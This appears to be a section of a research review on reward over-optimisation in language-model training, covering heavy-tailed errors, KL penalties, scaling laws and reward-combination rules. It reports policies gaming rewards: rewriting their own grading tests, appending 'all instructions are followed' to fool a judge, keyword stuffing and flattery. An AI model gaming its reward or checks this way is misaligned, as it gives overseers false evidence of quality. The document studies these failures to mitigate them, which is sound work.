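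Only the regressional mechanism, of the four mechanisms, shows up in a fixed set of honest answers. Fitting weights to such a set therefore corrects for the mildest problem. It can also make the other three worse if the score with the smallest errors is also the easiest to push to an extreme or to raise directly.

### When rare errors dominate

Error variance summarises ordinary mistakes, but a policy that optimises hard looks for extraordinary ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write a score as

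M = G + ξ

where G is the goal and ξ is the error. They keep only the options with the highest M and ask what happens to G as the selection gets stricter. If ξ is independent of G, the answer depends on the *tail* of ξ, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare.

- With a normally distributed goal and error, G keeps rising. Its correlation with M among the selected options fades, but very slowly.
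- With an exponentially distributed error and a goal limited to the range 0 to 1, G rises and then levels off, so further selection is useless. The paper calls this weak Goodhart.
- With the same goal and a power-law error, G rises, then falls back to what it was without any selection. The correlation between G and M turns negative on the way, which the paper calls strong Goodhart.

A power-law tail is *heavy* because the chance of an error above t shrinks like a power of t, such as 1/t³, which is more slowly than the e^(−t) of an exponential tail.

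Selecting for a higher score can favour lower quality even when the error is unrelated to quality, because a power-law error that has to exceed a higher threshold overshoots it by more on average. With a tail of 1/t³, an error known to exceed 10 averages 15, and one known to exceed 9 averages 13.5. Suppose an option is selected only if its score M is at least 10. An option with quality G = 0 needs an error of at least 10, so if selected it scores 15 on average. An option with G = 1 needs an error of at least 9, so if selected it scores 1 + 13.5 = 14.5 on average. Among the selected options, the worse ones therefore have higher scores on average.

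El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from this. If the goal and the score have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than about the top half can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule applies when the goal is bounded and the errors are heavy-tailed. In other cases, selection can be much stricter before it does harm. In one of their examples, where the goal also followed a power law, the harm began only at around the top four-millionth. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the score becomes an excellent guide to the goal among the highest scores.

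### Why a KL penalty may not help

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that heavy tails can make a KL penalty ineffective. If the starting policy's rewards have a heavy tail, then for any target average reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. That policy produces an extremely high-scoring answer on rare occasions and otherwise behaves like the starting policy. If errors in the reward cause the heavy tail and true quality has a light tail, such a policy is no better than the starting one.

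Suppose a policy raises the probability of scoring above t to 10/t. This adds at least 10 points to the average reward. The resulting KL divergence depends on how rare such scores were originally.

| Threshold t | New probability | KL cost if the original chance was 1/t³ | KL cost if it was e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain the same 10 points with almost no penalty by gaming more rarely and more extremely, whereas with the exponential tail that gain always requires about 10 units of divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit.

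These policies are only one family of high scorers, and Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will usually find them. A different measure of distance would rule them out. The chi-squared divergence squares each change in probability and divides the result by the original probability, so in the heavy-tailed example it rises from about 100,000 to 100 million between the two rows. According to a note in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post that the paper grew out of, Cassidy Laidlaw later proved that limiting this divergence bounds the gap between proxy and true reward, given a minimum correlation between them.

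### A sum takes the heavier tail

A mixed reward has a heavy-tailed error if even one of its components does. Suppose the metric's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, the judge's exceeds t with probability e^(−t), and the two are independent. The mixture multiplies the metric's error by w, so that error's contribution exceeds t with probability w³/t³. A smaller w makes large errors from the metric rarer, but their probability still falls in proportion to 1/t³. At w = 0.1, the comparison is as follows.

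| Error in the total reward above | Chance from the metric | Chance from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1 million | 15 in 1 million |
| 20 | 125 in 1 billion | 0.2 in 1 billion |

When the total error is 10 points, the judge is 15 times as likely as the metric to be the cause, but at 20 points the metric is more than 500 times as likely. A developer who studied the errors in a few thousand answers would see nothing wrong with the metric and would find its low weight reassuring. In general, the total error exceeds t whenever the heavy-tailed part exceeds t + c and the light-tailed part is above −c. For a suitable c the second condition usually holds, so the total's tail is about as heavy as that of the heavy-tailed part. Only giving the metric a weight of zero removes this heavy tail, unless the judge's score reliably falls when the metric gets very high.

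Bounding the component works better than reducing its weight, because a bounded score has no extreme tail. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. If the whole reward lies between 0 and 1, a standard inequality implies that raising its average by d requires a KL divergence of at least 2d², so a gain of 0.3 requires at least 0.18. The policy can no longer get that gain from rare extreme answers and has to change a substantial share of what it writes.

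The bound has to apply to each answer's score. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping the *average* reward makes the problem worse, because the policy can get close to the cap through a few extreme answers while the KL penalty pulls the rest back toward the starting model. Every component also needs its own bound, since capping a keyword count doesn't limit the score from a judge with an unlimited scale.

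GRPO partly guards against extreme rewards, because no answer's advantage in a group of 16 can exceed about 3.9. But if one answer scores 1,000 and the other 15 score between 0 and 1, those 15 all get nearly the same advantage, and the policy learns almost nothing from that prompt about which of them was better.

Real reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found score distributions that mostly looked normal or otherwise light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. The highest-scoring text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would add more than 13 units of divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Two models are a small sample, and a distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about errors.

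Most of the rewards in the experiments described earlier are also bounded, and policies gamed them anyway. Sahoo and Shenk capped each of their three counts, and the legal model still stopped giving answers. A cap limits the reward for one response, but a policy can still get the maximum every time with worthless responses.

Heavy tails therefore can't explain those failures, and a better explanation is that the errors were not independent of quality. For normally distributed G and ξ, each extra point of M changes the expected goal by

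(V + c)/(V + U + 2c)

where V is the variance of the goal, U the variance of the error and c their covariance. With V = 1, U = 0.8 and c = 0, this is 0.56, the same discount as in the regressional case. With V = 1, U = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so a higher score means a worse answer even though neither tail is heavy. Gaming creates that kind of negative covariance, because the answers that the scores overrate most are the ones in which the policy has replaced content with tricks.

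Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study what happens when the goal and the error are not independent. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, selection still raises the goal without limit, whatever their covariance. They also construct an example with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the goal is low. In that example, selection drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. They leave open whether combining several proxy metrics can make the total more robust, and suggest looking for aggregation rules that would.

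## When does further training on a mixed reward lower true quality?

Most measurements of the turning point, where further training starts to lower true quality, come from experiments with a single score. There are fewer results for mixed rewards, and they rely on methods from the single-score work.

### The curve for a single score

Most later work builds on an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Human ratings cost too much to collect throughout a training run, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels, then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the gold score throughout.

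They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, in which the starting model writes n answers and the small reward model selects the one it scores highest. With both methods the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score closely followed

- d·(α − β·d) for best-of-n
- d·(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning

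where α governs the early climb and β the damage that builds up later. Both depend on the reward model. Setting the slope of the first formula to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain has gone at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1 when the KL divergence is 4 and is back to zero when it is 16. Under the second formula, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

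Gao's team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models led to higher peak gold scores. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty worked like stopping early because it didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, though the team warned that this might depend on their settings.

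Retraining the reward model on fresh answers should delay the fall in true quality. If the same curve applies in each of k rounds, the formula for reinforcement learning gains an extra term, β·d·log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from four to eight. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

### What later work has added

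The same rise and fall can occur without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found over-optimisation in methods that train directly on preference pairs. It also occurs with rubrics. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), policies trained on first-draft rubrics for health and finance peaked early and then declined quickly. The decline came later when the researchers refined the rubrics using several strong and varied answers.

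How far quality falls varies a lot. In the rubric experiments of Yang and colleagues, the stronger judge's score over the last 200 steps averaged 3 points below its peak on medical questions and 17 points below it on science questions. *MEND* (2026) reports a similar contrast in image generation between two rewards used with the same training method. Over 200 updates on PickScore, a model of people's preferences between images, the other evaluators' scores kept rising, but ever more slowly. Training on a predictor of aesthetic ratings raised that predictor's score from 5.2 to 9.7 while every other evaluator's score collapsed. In some runs, such as Sahoo and Shenk's legal one, quality never rose in the first place.

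Gao's team found no clean rule for how the turning point depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simplified setting in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such answers scores about σ·√(2·log N) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the data cannot point to anything better than the best of those. A KL budget of K allows roughly as much selection as picking the best of e^K answers. The possible gain is therefore at most

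σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A budget much larger than log(pM) gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. If p = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only about a quarter.

In experiments where a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well. These experiments selected and reweighted existing answers without training a policy, so the rule still needs to be tested in reinforcement learning.

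### Why progress turns into harm

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric explanation. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The average reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation, so a reward defines a direction in the space of frequencies. The attainable policies fill a solid with flat faces in that space.

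The angle between the proxy and the true reward, after removing anything no policy can affect, measures how much they differ. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies the same way. If it is below 90 degrees, a policy that starts inside the solid formed by all achievable policies and moves in the proxy's direction also improves the true reward. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can't go further in that direction. Further training then moves it along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which can lower the true reward.

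Suppose that true quality is the judged score alone, and let j and m be the gains in a policy's average judged score and metric since training began. On a plot of j and m, the mixed reward w·m + (1 − w)·j rises fastest in a direction at an angle θ from the j axis, where tan θ = w/(1 − w), so changing the weight w rotates this direction. Suppose also that a length limit keeps 0.8·j + 0.6·m below some ceiling. Once the policy reaches the ceiling, each step of length 1 along it trades 0.6 of judged score for 0.8 of metric, or the reverse. Further training on the reward then lowers true quality if 0.8·w is more than 0.6·(1 − w), that is, if w is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

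| w | Angle from true quality | Change in quality per step before the ceiling | Change in quality per step along the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 23° | +0.92 | +0.60 |
| 0.42 | 36° | +0.81 | +0.60 |
| 0.44 | 38° | +0.79 | −0.60 |
| 0.57 | 53° | +0.60 | −0.60 |

Runs with weights of 0.42 and 0.44 look almost the same until they reach the ceiling, after which one keeps improving and the other gets worse. A sweep of short runs would not show this difference.

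With two components, changing w rotates the reward only within the plane that contains them both. If true quality depends on something that neither score measures, its direction lies outside that plane, and no weight can bring the angle between it and the reward to zero. Training may also fail to follow the reward's new direction, as it often did in the process-modelling experiments of *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*.

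### A rule for stopping in time

Karwowski and colleagues turn the geometry into a stopping rule. Suppose a designer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. A training step at an angle φ to the proxy is then at most φ + θ away from the true reward, so it can't do harm if φ + θ is below 90 degrees. That is the same as requiring cos φ to be above sin θ. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is cos φ times the length of the proxy's vector, which gives the rule:

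stop when (gain in proxy reward)/(distance moved) < sin θ · (length of the proxy's vector)

In the example with w = 0.57, the gain per unit of distance, divided by the vector's length, is 1 before the ceiling and 0.28 along it. The second figure is below sin θ, which is 0.80, so the rule stops training at the ceiling, before further training would lower quality. At w = 0.30 the same figure along the ceiling is 0.24 and sin θ is 0.39, so the rule stops there too, although further training would have raised quality. It stops early because it guards against every reward within the angle θ that could be the true one.

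The experiments used small artificial tasks, such as finding a path across a grid. Each proxy blended the true reward R₀ with a random reward R₁, as (1 − t)·R₀ + t·R₁. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the kind of task.

A developer training a language model would struggle to use the rule. Nobody knows θ, and the guarantee no longer holds if the developer's guess is too small. The distance is also hard to measure when each possible text is a separate situation. KL divergence is not a simple substitute. In the OpenAI experiments, the proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to d even at large distances, so watching that curve for a slowdown would have given no warning.

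### A mixture that peaks and falls

The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a controlled comparison in which adding a second component to the reward seems to have lowered true quality. A model that reasons before writing a query was trained twice from the same starting point. One run rewarded only the quality of the query. The other also subtracted a penalty for the length of the reasoning, whether or not the query was good.

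| Reward | Quality before training | Reported earlier value | Quality at the end | Hard failures at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 65.5% | 73.6% (peak) | 73.2% | 3.6% |
| Quality and length penalty | 65.5% | 72.8% | 64.8% | 10.5% |

At first, training on the mixed reward cut the median reasoning length from 52 tokens to 6 with nearly the same quality. With further training, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely, and quality ended slightly below where it began. Longer training alone probably didn't cause the decline, because the run rewarded only for quality lost just 0.4 points after its peak.

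### Proxy points in a two-part reward

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) believe that *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* was the first study of over-optimisation in composite rewards. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line in conversations from the DailyDialog dataset.

The reward had two components. METEOR, the proxy metric, compares the model's line with the one in the original conversation, counting matching words and synonyms and taking account of phrasing. The other component was a trained classifier that sorts lines by intent, such as asking a question or giving information. It judged quality very narrowly, giving 1 if the model's line had the same intent as the original and 0 otherwise.

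The held-out evaluation averaged six other automatic measures, three of overlap with the original line and three of diversity. These were chosen so that pushing either reward too far would lower the evaluation score. The experiment can therefore show how to handle over-optimisation but not how common it is.

They first trained policies on each reward alone, with no KL penalty. In both cases, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the reward value at which the score starts to fall that reward's *proxy point*, because beyond it the reward is no longer a useful proxy.

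The two separate proxy points need not be the right targets when both rewards are in use. Suppose, as a simple example, that raising the two scores by x and y changes the evaluation by

x + y − ½·(x² + x·y + y²)

If training on the first score doesn't change the second, the evaluation peaks at x = 1 with a gain of 0.5, and the same holds for y. But raising both x and y to 1 also gives a gain of only 0.5, because the two increases do some of the same damage. The best pair is x = y = 2/3, with a gain of 0.67. If the scores are correlated, so that training on one also raises the other, the separate peaks move again.

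Moskovitz and colleagues recorded both rewards and the evaluation score throughout the single-reward runs. To find the joint point, they fitted a smooth surface to the results and took its highest point. They ignored regions with little data. The later experiments used targets of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, and the joint point worked better than the two separate ones.

### Letting the weights change during training

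Their constrained method aims for these targets instead of maximising a weighted sum. Among the policies that reach both targets, it looks for the one closest to the starting model:

minimise KL(π, π₀) subject to average METEOR = 0.23 and average intent = 0.48

Each component i has a weight μᵢ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, which changes during training. If vᵢ is the component's current average, τᵢ its target and η a small step size, the basic update is

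μᵢ ← μᵢ + η·(τᵢ − vᵢ)

When METEOR averages 0.20, its weight rises, and matching the original line earns more reward. When METEOR averages 0.26, its weight falls and can become negative, in which case a further rise in METEOR lowers the reward. A squashing function keeps the applied weights between −1 and 1.

A fixed weight may not achieve the same result. In the earlier ceiling example, a weight of exactly 3/7 makes every point along the ceiling equally good, and any other weight sends the policy to one end. A weight that responds to the scores can hold the policy somewhere in between. Moskovitz and colleagues make the related point that even fixing the weights at their ideal final values from the start is not guaranteed to give the same result.

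Of the versions compared, the one above did best by the end of training, slightly ahead of one that required each score only to reach its target and let it rise further. Both beat ordinary training with fixed weights. The amount of tuning was comparable, since the fixed weights were the best of ten combinations and finding the proxy points had also taken ten runs. A third version maximised the weighted sum but forbade either score to pass its target. It was unstable because maximising the sum kept pushing the scores against those limits.

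When both targets were set 10% lower, the evaluation score improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. When both were set 10% higher, the policy pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful and did worse.

Moskovitz and colleagues also trained for three times the usual 128,000 steps. The constrained method was more stable than the fixed weights, which they had tuned for the shorter run. But in one of its three runs, METEOR fell below its target after about twice the usual number of steps, and the evaluation score fell with it.

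### Searching for the targets in one run

Ten runs to find the targets is a lot for a large model, so Moskovitz and colleagues tried to find them during a single run with the Nelder–Mead method. With two targets, the method keeps three candidate pairs, which form a triangle on a plot. It trains the policy towards each pair and measures the resulting evaluation score. It then replaces the worst pair, usually trying first a point across the line between the other two, and repeats. At the end, it returns the best pair measured.

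This took 256,000 steps, compared with 1.28 million for ten ordinary runs, and the resulting policy performed well. Some searches stopped at a local peak instead of the highest one. The range of attainable pairs was also small, so the first triangle had a fair chance of containing a decent pair.

An appendix adds a third component, BLEU, another measure of word overlap. The search again beat fixed weights, this time the best of 15 combinations, while using a third of the training steps. But BLEU was also one of the six measures in the evaluation score, so this test seems less independent than the main one.

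The study's biggest weakness is its use of automatic metrics as the truth. In one sample conversation, someone just rejected by New York University says how much they wanted to get in. The constrained policy replies "What did you do?" and earns an evaluation score of 0.65. The original line, "I am really sorry to hear that," is obviously better. The study shows that changing weights can keep a small model near a chosen point, but not that people would prefer its conversation.

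The method also requires repeated measurements of the score used as the ground truth. The main experiments measured this evaluation score 20 times per run. Five measurements per run gave a surface with much the same shape, so measuring less often could reduce the cost of human ratings.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a single reward model, using the most conservative proxy point from several runs. It also replaces the squashing function with a cap, because squashing kept the weights high for too long after a score had reached its target. The original method guarantees, at best, that the *average* of the policies and weights over training converges. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) guarantees convergence for the final policy and weights.

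### Where the errors lie

The shape of the curve depends on which answers the reward overrates and how often the starting model writes them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows this with a five-output example that can be calculated exactly. The policy gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(λ·R), the same formula as training with a KL penalty of 1/λ. The last two columns are calculated from that formula.

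| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Probability at λ = 6 | Probability at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1% | 0% |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 13% | 0% |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 55% | 20% |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 25% | 47% |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 6% | 33% |

The average true reward starts at 0.3085, climbs to about 0.67 near λ = 6 and falls to 0.398 at λ = 20. At first the policy mostly replaces the worthless output a with the good output c. Outputs d and e have higher proxy scores but are rare at the start, so they take over later. With best-of-n sampling, the average true reward also peaks, at 0.680, and then falls towards 0.100 as e comes to win every time.

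Wahi's second proxy gives an undeserved score of 0.90 to `a`, the most common output. True reward then falls from the start of training because the policy already writes `a` half the time.

Both of these are single proxies, but the same numbers can illustrate a mixture. The second proxy scores the five outputs 0.90, 0.50, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.10. In an equal mixture of the two, c comes first with 0.825 and d second with 0.66. True reward then reaches about 0.89 at λ = 20 and approaches 0.90, the best possible, as λ grows. Because the two proxies overrate different outputs, c stays first for any weight on proxy A between about 0.06 and 0.79. This fails if both proxies overrate the same output. A sixth output with a true reward of 0.2 and a score of 0.95 on both proxies would beat c at every weight, and enough training would lead to it.

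### Predicting the gain before training

A developer would like to know the curve in advance. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, estimate its first part from answers that several people have rated. If K is the KL divergence, the expected gain in human rating is approximately

A·√K + B·K

With d = √K this is d·(A + B·d), the same form as OpenAI's best-of-n curve. The difference is that Choi and colleagues calculate the coefficients before any optimisation. Let r be the proxy score, h the human rating measured from its average, and z the proxy score in standard deviations from its own average. Then

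- A = √2 · E[h·z]
- B = E[h·z²] − ⅔ · E[h·z] · E[z³]

A is positive if people tend to prefer answers with higher proxy scores. The first part of B is negative if answers with unusually high or low proxy scores are worse than average. The second part corrects for a lopsided distribution of proxy scores. If A is positive and B is negative, the gain begins to level off.

To test the forecasts, they estimated A and B from 30% of the answers in a dataset and predicted the gain from favouring high-scoring answers among the other 70%. The table gives average errors at K = 0.10, in each dataset's own units.

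| Data and proxy | Actual gain | Error with A and B | Error with A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, one human rater | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o as judge | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Translations, one human rater | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 |
| Stories, one human rater | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

These tests all used single scores, but the formulas should also apply to a mixed reward with a fixed weight, because it too is a single score. Each candidate weight needs its own A and B, which a developer could calculate from the same ratings. The previous section's conclusion also needs qualifying, because A is proportional to the correlation between the reward and the human ratings. For a very small amount of optimisation, the weight that best predicts quality is therefore also the best one to train on. With further training, the best weight for prediction and the best weight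 for training can differ.

The forecasts cover only very gentle optimisation. Choi and colleagues checked them up to a divergence of K = 0.10, but choosing the better of two answers already gives about 0.19. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a second reward model in place of human raters, the gain was 0.021, about half of the 0.042 that ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same divergence. A negative B indicates diminishing returns, but the method can't predict where quality will peak or whether it will fall.

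## Which other ways of combining the two scores reduce gaming?

A weighted sum lets a high score on one component pay for a low score on the other. Four other rules restrict that exchange. With m for the metric and j for the judged score, they are

- gate: j if m ≥ t, otherwise 0
- minimum: min(m, j)
- product: m·j
- capped sum: w·min(m, a) + (1 − w)·min(j, b)

The table applies them to the answers from the earlier example, with t = 0.50, w = 0.43, a = 0.70 and b = 0.85.

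| Answer | Metric | Judge | Plain sum | Gate | Minimum | Product | Capped sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Stuffed | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Flattering | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Stuffed, improved | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

All five rules rank the honest answer highest among the first three answers. Once the policy learns to stuff more smoothly, the plain sum and the product rank the stuffed answer highest, while the other three rules still rank the honest one highest.

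Adding exponents to the product can put the honest answer first. With m^0.35·j^0.65, the honest answer scores 0.72, the improved stuffed answer 0.68 and the flattering one 0.66. If the two exponents add up to one, any exponent on the metric between about 0.24 and 0.42 works, whereas no weight works for the plain sum. The capped sum works over a wider range, with any w between about 0.14 and 0.71. Mixing the two gamed answers doesn't help the policy either. Under the minimum, flattering four times out of seven and stuffing the rest earns an average of 0.41, well below the honest answer's 0.60.

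These successes depend on settings chosen with knowledge of how the honest answer scored. A gate at 0.65 would reject the honest answer and pick the stuffed one, and a gate at 0.25 would let the flattering one win. Taking the minimum requires no threshold, but the two scores must be on comparable scales. If the metric ran from 0 to 0.5, the honest answer would score 0.30 and the improved stuffed answer 0.50.

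If another answer beats the honest one on both scores, any rule that rewards higher scores will rank it at least as high. Suppose the policy adds flattery to the honest answer without lowering the metric, and the judged score rises from 0.80 to 1.00. The plain sum, the gate and the product all give full credit for that increase. The capped sum rises by only 0.03, and the minimum doesn't change because the metric is the lower score. So these rules mainly stop a policy from raising one score at the expense of the other, and only the cap and the minimum limit what it gains by inflating one.

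### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA tested a gate on mathematics problems, using two fixed checks and no judge. The easy reward, for staying within 4,000 tokens, counted only if the answer was correct. As described earlier, increasing the weight of correctness relative to length had barely changed the share of overlong answers until the ratio reached four to one.

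In Li and colleagues' example, the shortcut earns 1.10 under the sum and a serious attempt earns 1.01. Under the gate, the shortcut earns both rewards one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so it averages 0.20, while the serious attempt still earns 1.01. The gate also removes the push towards short wrong answers on hard prompts, because if every answer in a group is wrong, every reward is zero and the policy doesn't change.

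The results for DeepSeek-R1-7B are below. Each cell gives accuracy and then the share of overlong answers, both in per cent.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO, sum | GRPO, gate | GDPO, sum | GDPO, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 55.4 / 85.6 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
| AMC | 82.9 / 57.2 | 83.8 / 0.6 | 82.9 / 8.6 | 84.0 / 0.3 | 85.9 / 3.8 |
| MATH | 93.6 / 26.0 | 94.1 / 0.5 | 93.2 / 2.7 | 93.9 / 0.1 | 93.9 / 1.4 |
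| Minerva | 49.8 / 41.8 | 53.2 / 0.2 | 53.2 / 2.5 | 53.8 / 0.1 | 53.4 / 1.0 |
| Olympiad | 58.2 / 60.6 | 60.2 / 1.1 | 59.1 / 10.3 | 59.7 / 0.4 | 60.8 / 6.2 |

With GDPO, the gate raised average accuracy over the five benchmarks from 68.9% to 70.3%. On AIME, the hardest benchmark, GDPO scored below the original model without the gate and above it with the gate. With GRPO, the average stayed at 68.3% because a gain on AIME offset small losses elsewhere. So the gate helped accuracy mainly when combined with GDPO's separate normalisation.

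Some of the gain probably came from letting the model write more, since the gate removes the reward for brevity on every problem the model gets wrong. A fairer test would compare the gate with a plain sum whose weight produces the same share of overlong answers. Liu and colleagues do report that gated models scored higher on correctness than models with only a changed weight. They also found that changing the weights had more predictable effects with the gate in place. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 then steadily raised the share of overlong answers.

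### What a gate costs

The first drawback of a gate is that it gives no feedback on prompts where no answer passes, which are often the ones where the policy has most to learn. *VeriGate* (2026) addresses this by using a process reward model, which rates the individual steps of a solution, as the second scorer. Training uses those ratings only when the correctness check gives no learning signal. When the ratings were the whole reward, they rose quickly while correctness stayed nearly flat. With the restriction, ratings and correctness rose together.

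Requiring an answer to pass several tests makes the reward sparser and false failures more common. *AdvancedIF* (2025) describes such a reward, which is 1 if a judge accepts every criterion in a list and 0 otherwise. If the judge independently rejects each satisfied criterion 5% of the time, a perfect answer to a prompt with ten criteria passes only 60% of the time, although its average score on the criteria would be 0.95. A policy that independently meets each criterion 80% of the time meets all ten in only 11% of its answers.

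The all-or-nothing rule didn't stop the model from gaming the judge either. Early in those experiments, the model began adding statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. A better-trained judge helped, and adding two criteria specifically about such tricks fixed the problem.

Random false failures may be tolerable for a single gate. In the leaflet example, a checker that wrongly fails the honest answer 10% of the time cuts its average reward from 0.80 to 0.72, which is still higher than the improved stuffed answer's 0.55. The stuffed answer gets more reward only if the false failure rate exceeds about 31%. Systematic errors are worse. For example, if a readability formula always fails leaflets that contain long drug names, the policy gets more reward by leaving the names out.

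The third drawback is that the gate doesn't reward readability above the threshold. A leaflet with a readability of 0.50 gets the same reward from the gate as one with 0.90, so the policy has no incentive to exceed the minimum and may trade readability for a higher judged score. Pyatkin and colleagues' judge bonus has a similar cut-off, and CALIF has one at each end of its likelihood band.

Penalties with thresholds have the same weakness. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Tarek and Beheshti (2025) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on medical questions. A correct answer in the right format earned 1 point. A model lost up to 0.5 points if text in its reasoning section resembled a bare announcement of the answer, and lost more if it wrote too many words before that section. Neither penalty applied below its threshold.

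The Qwen model's share of gamed answers fell from 23% to 5% on familiar questions and from 45% to 20% on a different medical test. Llama's share fell from 11% to 6% on the familiar questions but rose from 32% to 36% on the other test. Tarek and Beheshti measured gaming on 200 questions per test, using the same detectors that set the penalties, so even Qwen's improvement may partly come from learning to stay under the detectors' thresholds.

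### Helping the weakest score

Using the lower of the two scores as the reward avoids a sudden drop, but it ignores the higher score. If the metric is the lower score for every answer in a group, the policy learns nothing from the judge on that prompt.

Yuan and colleagues propose a softer version of the minimum for the mathematics model that had learned to give short wrong answers. The reward is still a weighted sum, but the weights change at regular intervals during training. A component gets more weight if its average lags behind the others, if its scores fluctuate or if it has stopped improving. Average accuracy reached 60.7%, compared with 37.5% under fixed equal weights and 55.9% before training.

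Compliance with the format dropped from 94.4% under fixed weights to 70.2%, and the length score dropped from 94.2 to 69.3. That seems a good trade-off for a mathematics model, but the formula gave accuracy more weight because it lagged, not because it was the more important goal. A component that lagged because its scorer was faulty would also get more weight.

### Multiplying the scores

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) directly compared multiplying the two scores with adding them in *Right in the Right Way*. Their reward multiplies a pass-or-fail check by the score of a *discriminator*, a model that estimates the probability that an answer came from a set of example answers rather than from the policy. The discriminator trains alongside the policy, so it can learn to recognise new ways of gaming the reward.

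In one task, the model had to reach a target number by combining three or four integers. The check was deliberately weak: the model returned both its solution and the file of tests that would grade it, so it could earn the reward by rewriting the tests. Training on the check alone led to cheating in more than 96% of answers, with or without a KL penalty. With the product, the rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

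Adding the two scores worked much worse than multiplying them on this task. Suppose a rewritten test file always passes but the discriminator gives it 0.05, while an honest attempt passes half the time and gets 0.50. Adding gives cheating a reward of 1.05 and honesty an average of 1.00, while multiplying gives them 0.05 and 0.25. On a second task, fixing bugs in code, the two rules performed about equally well, because small edits that resembled human fixes were also a good way to pass the tests.

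Multiplying the scores worked here because cheating received a low second score. A fixed judge that gave the rewritten tests a high score would have multiplied the reward by a high number. Cheating still rose briefly around step 30 before the discriminator learned to recognise it, even though a tenth of the example answers contained cheating.

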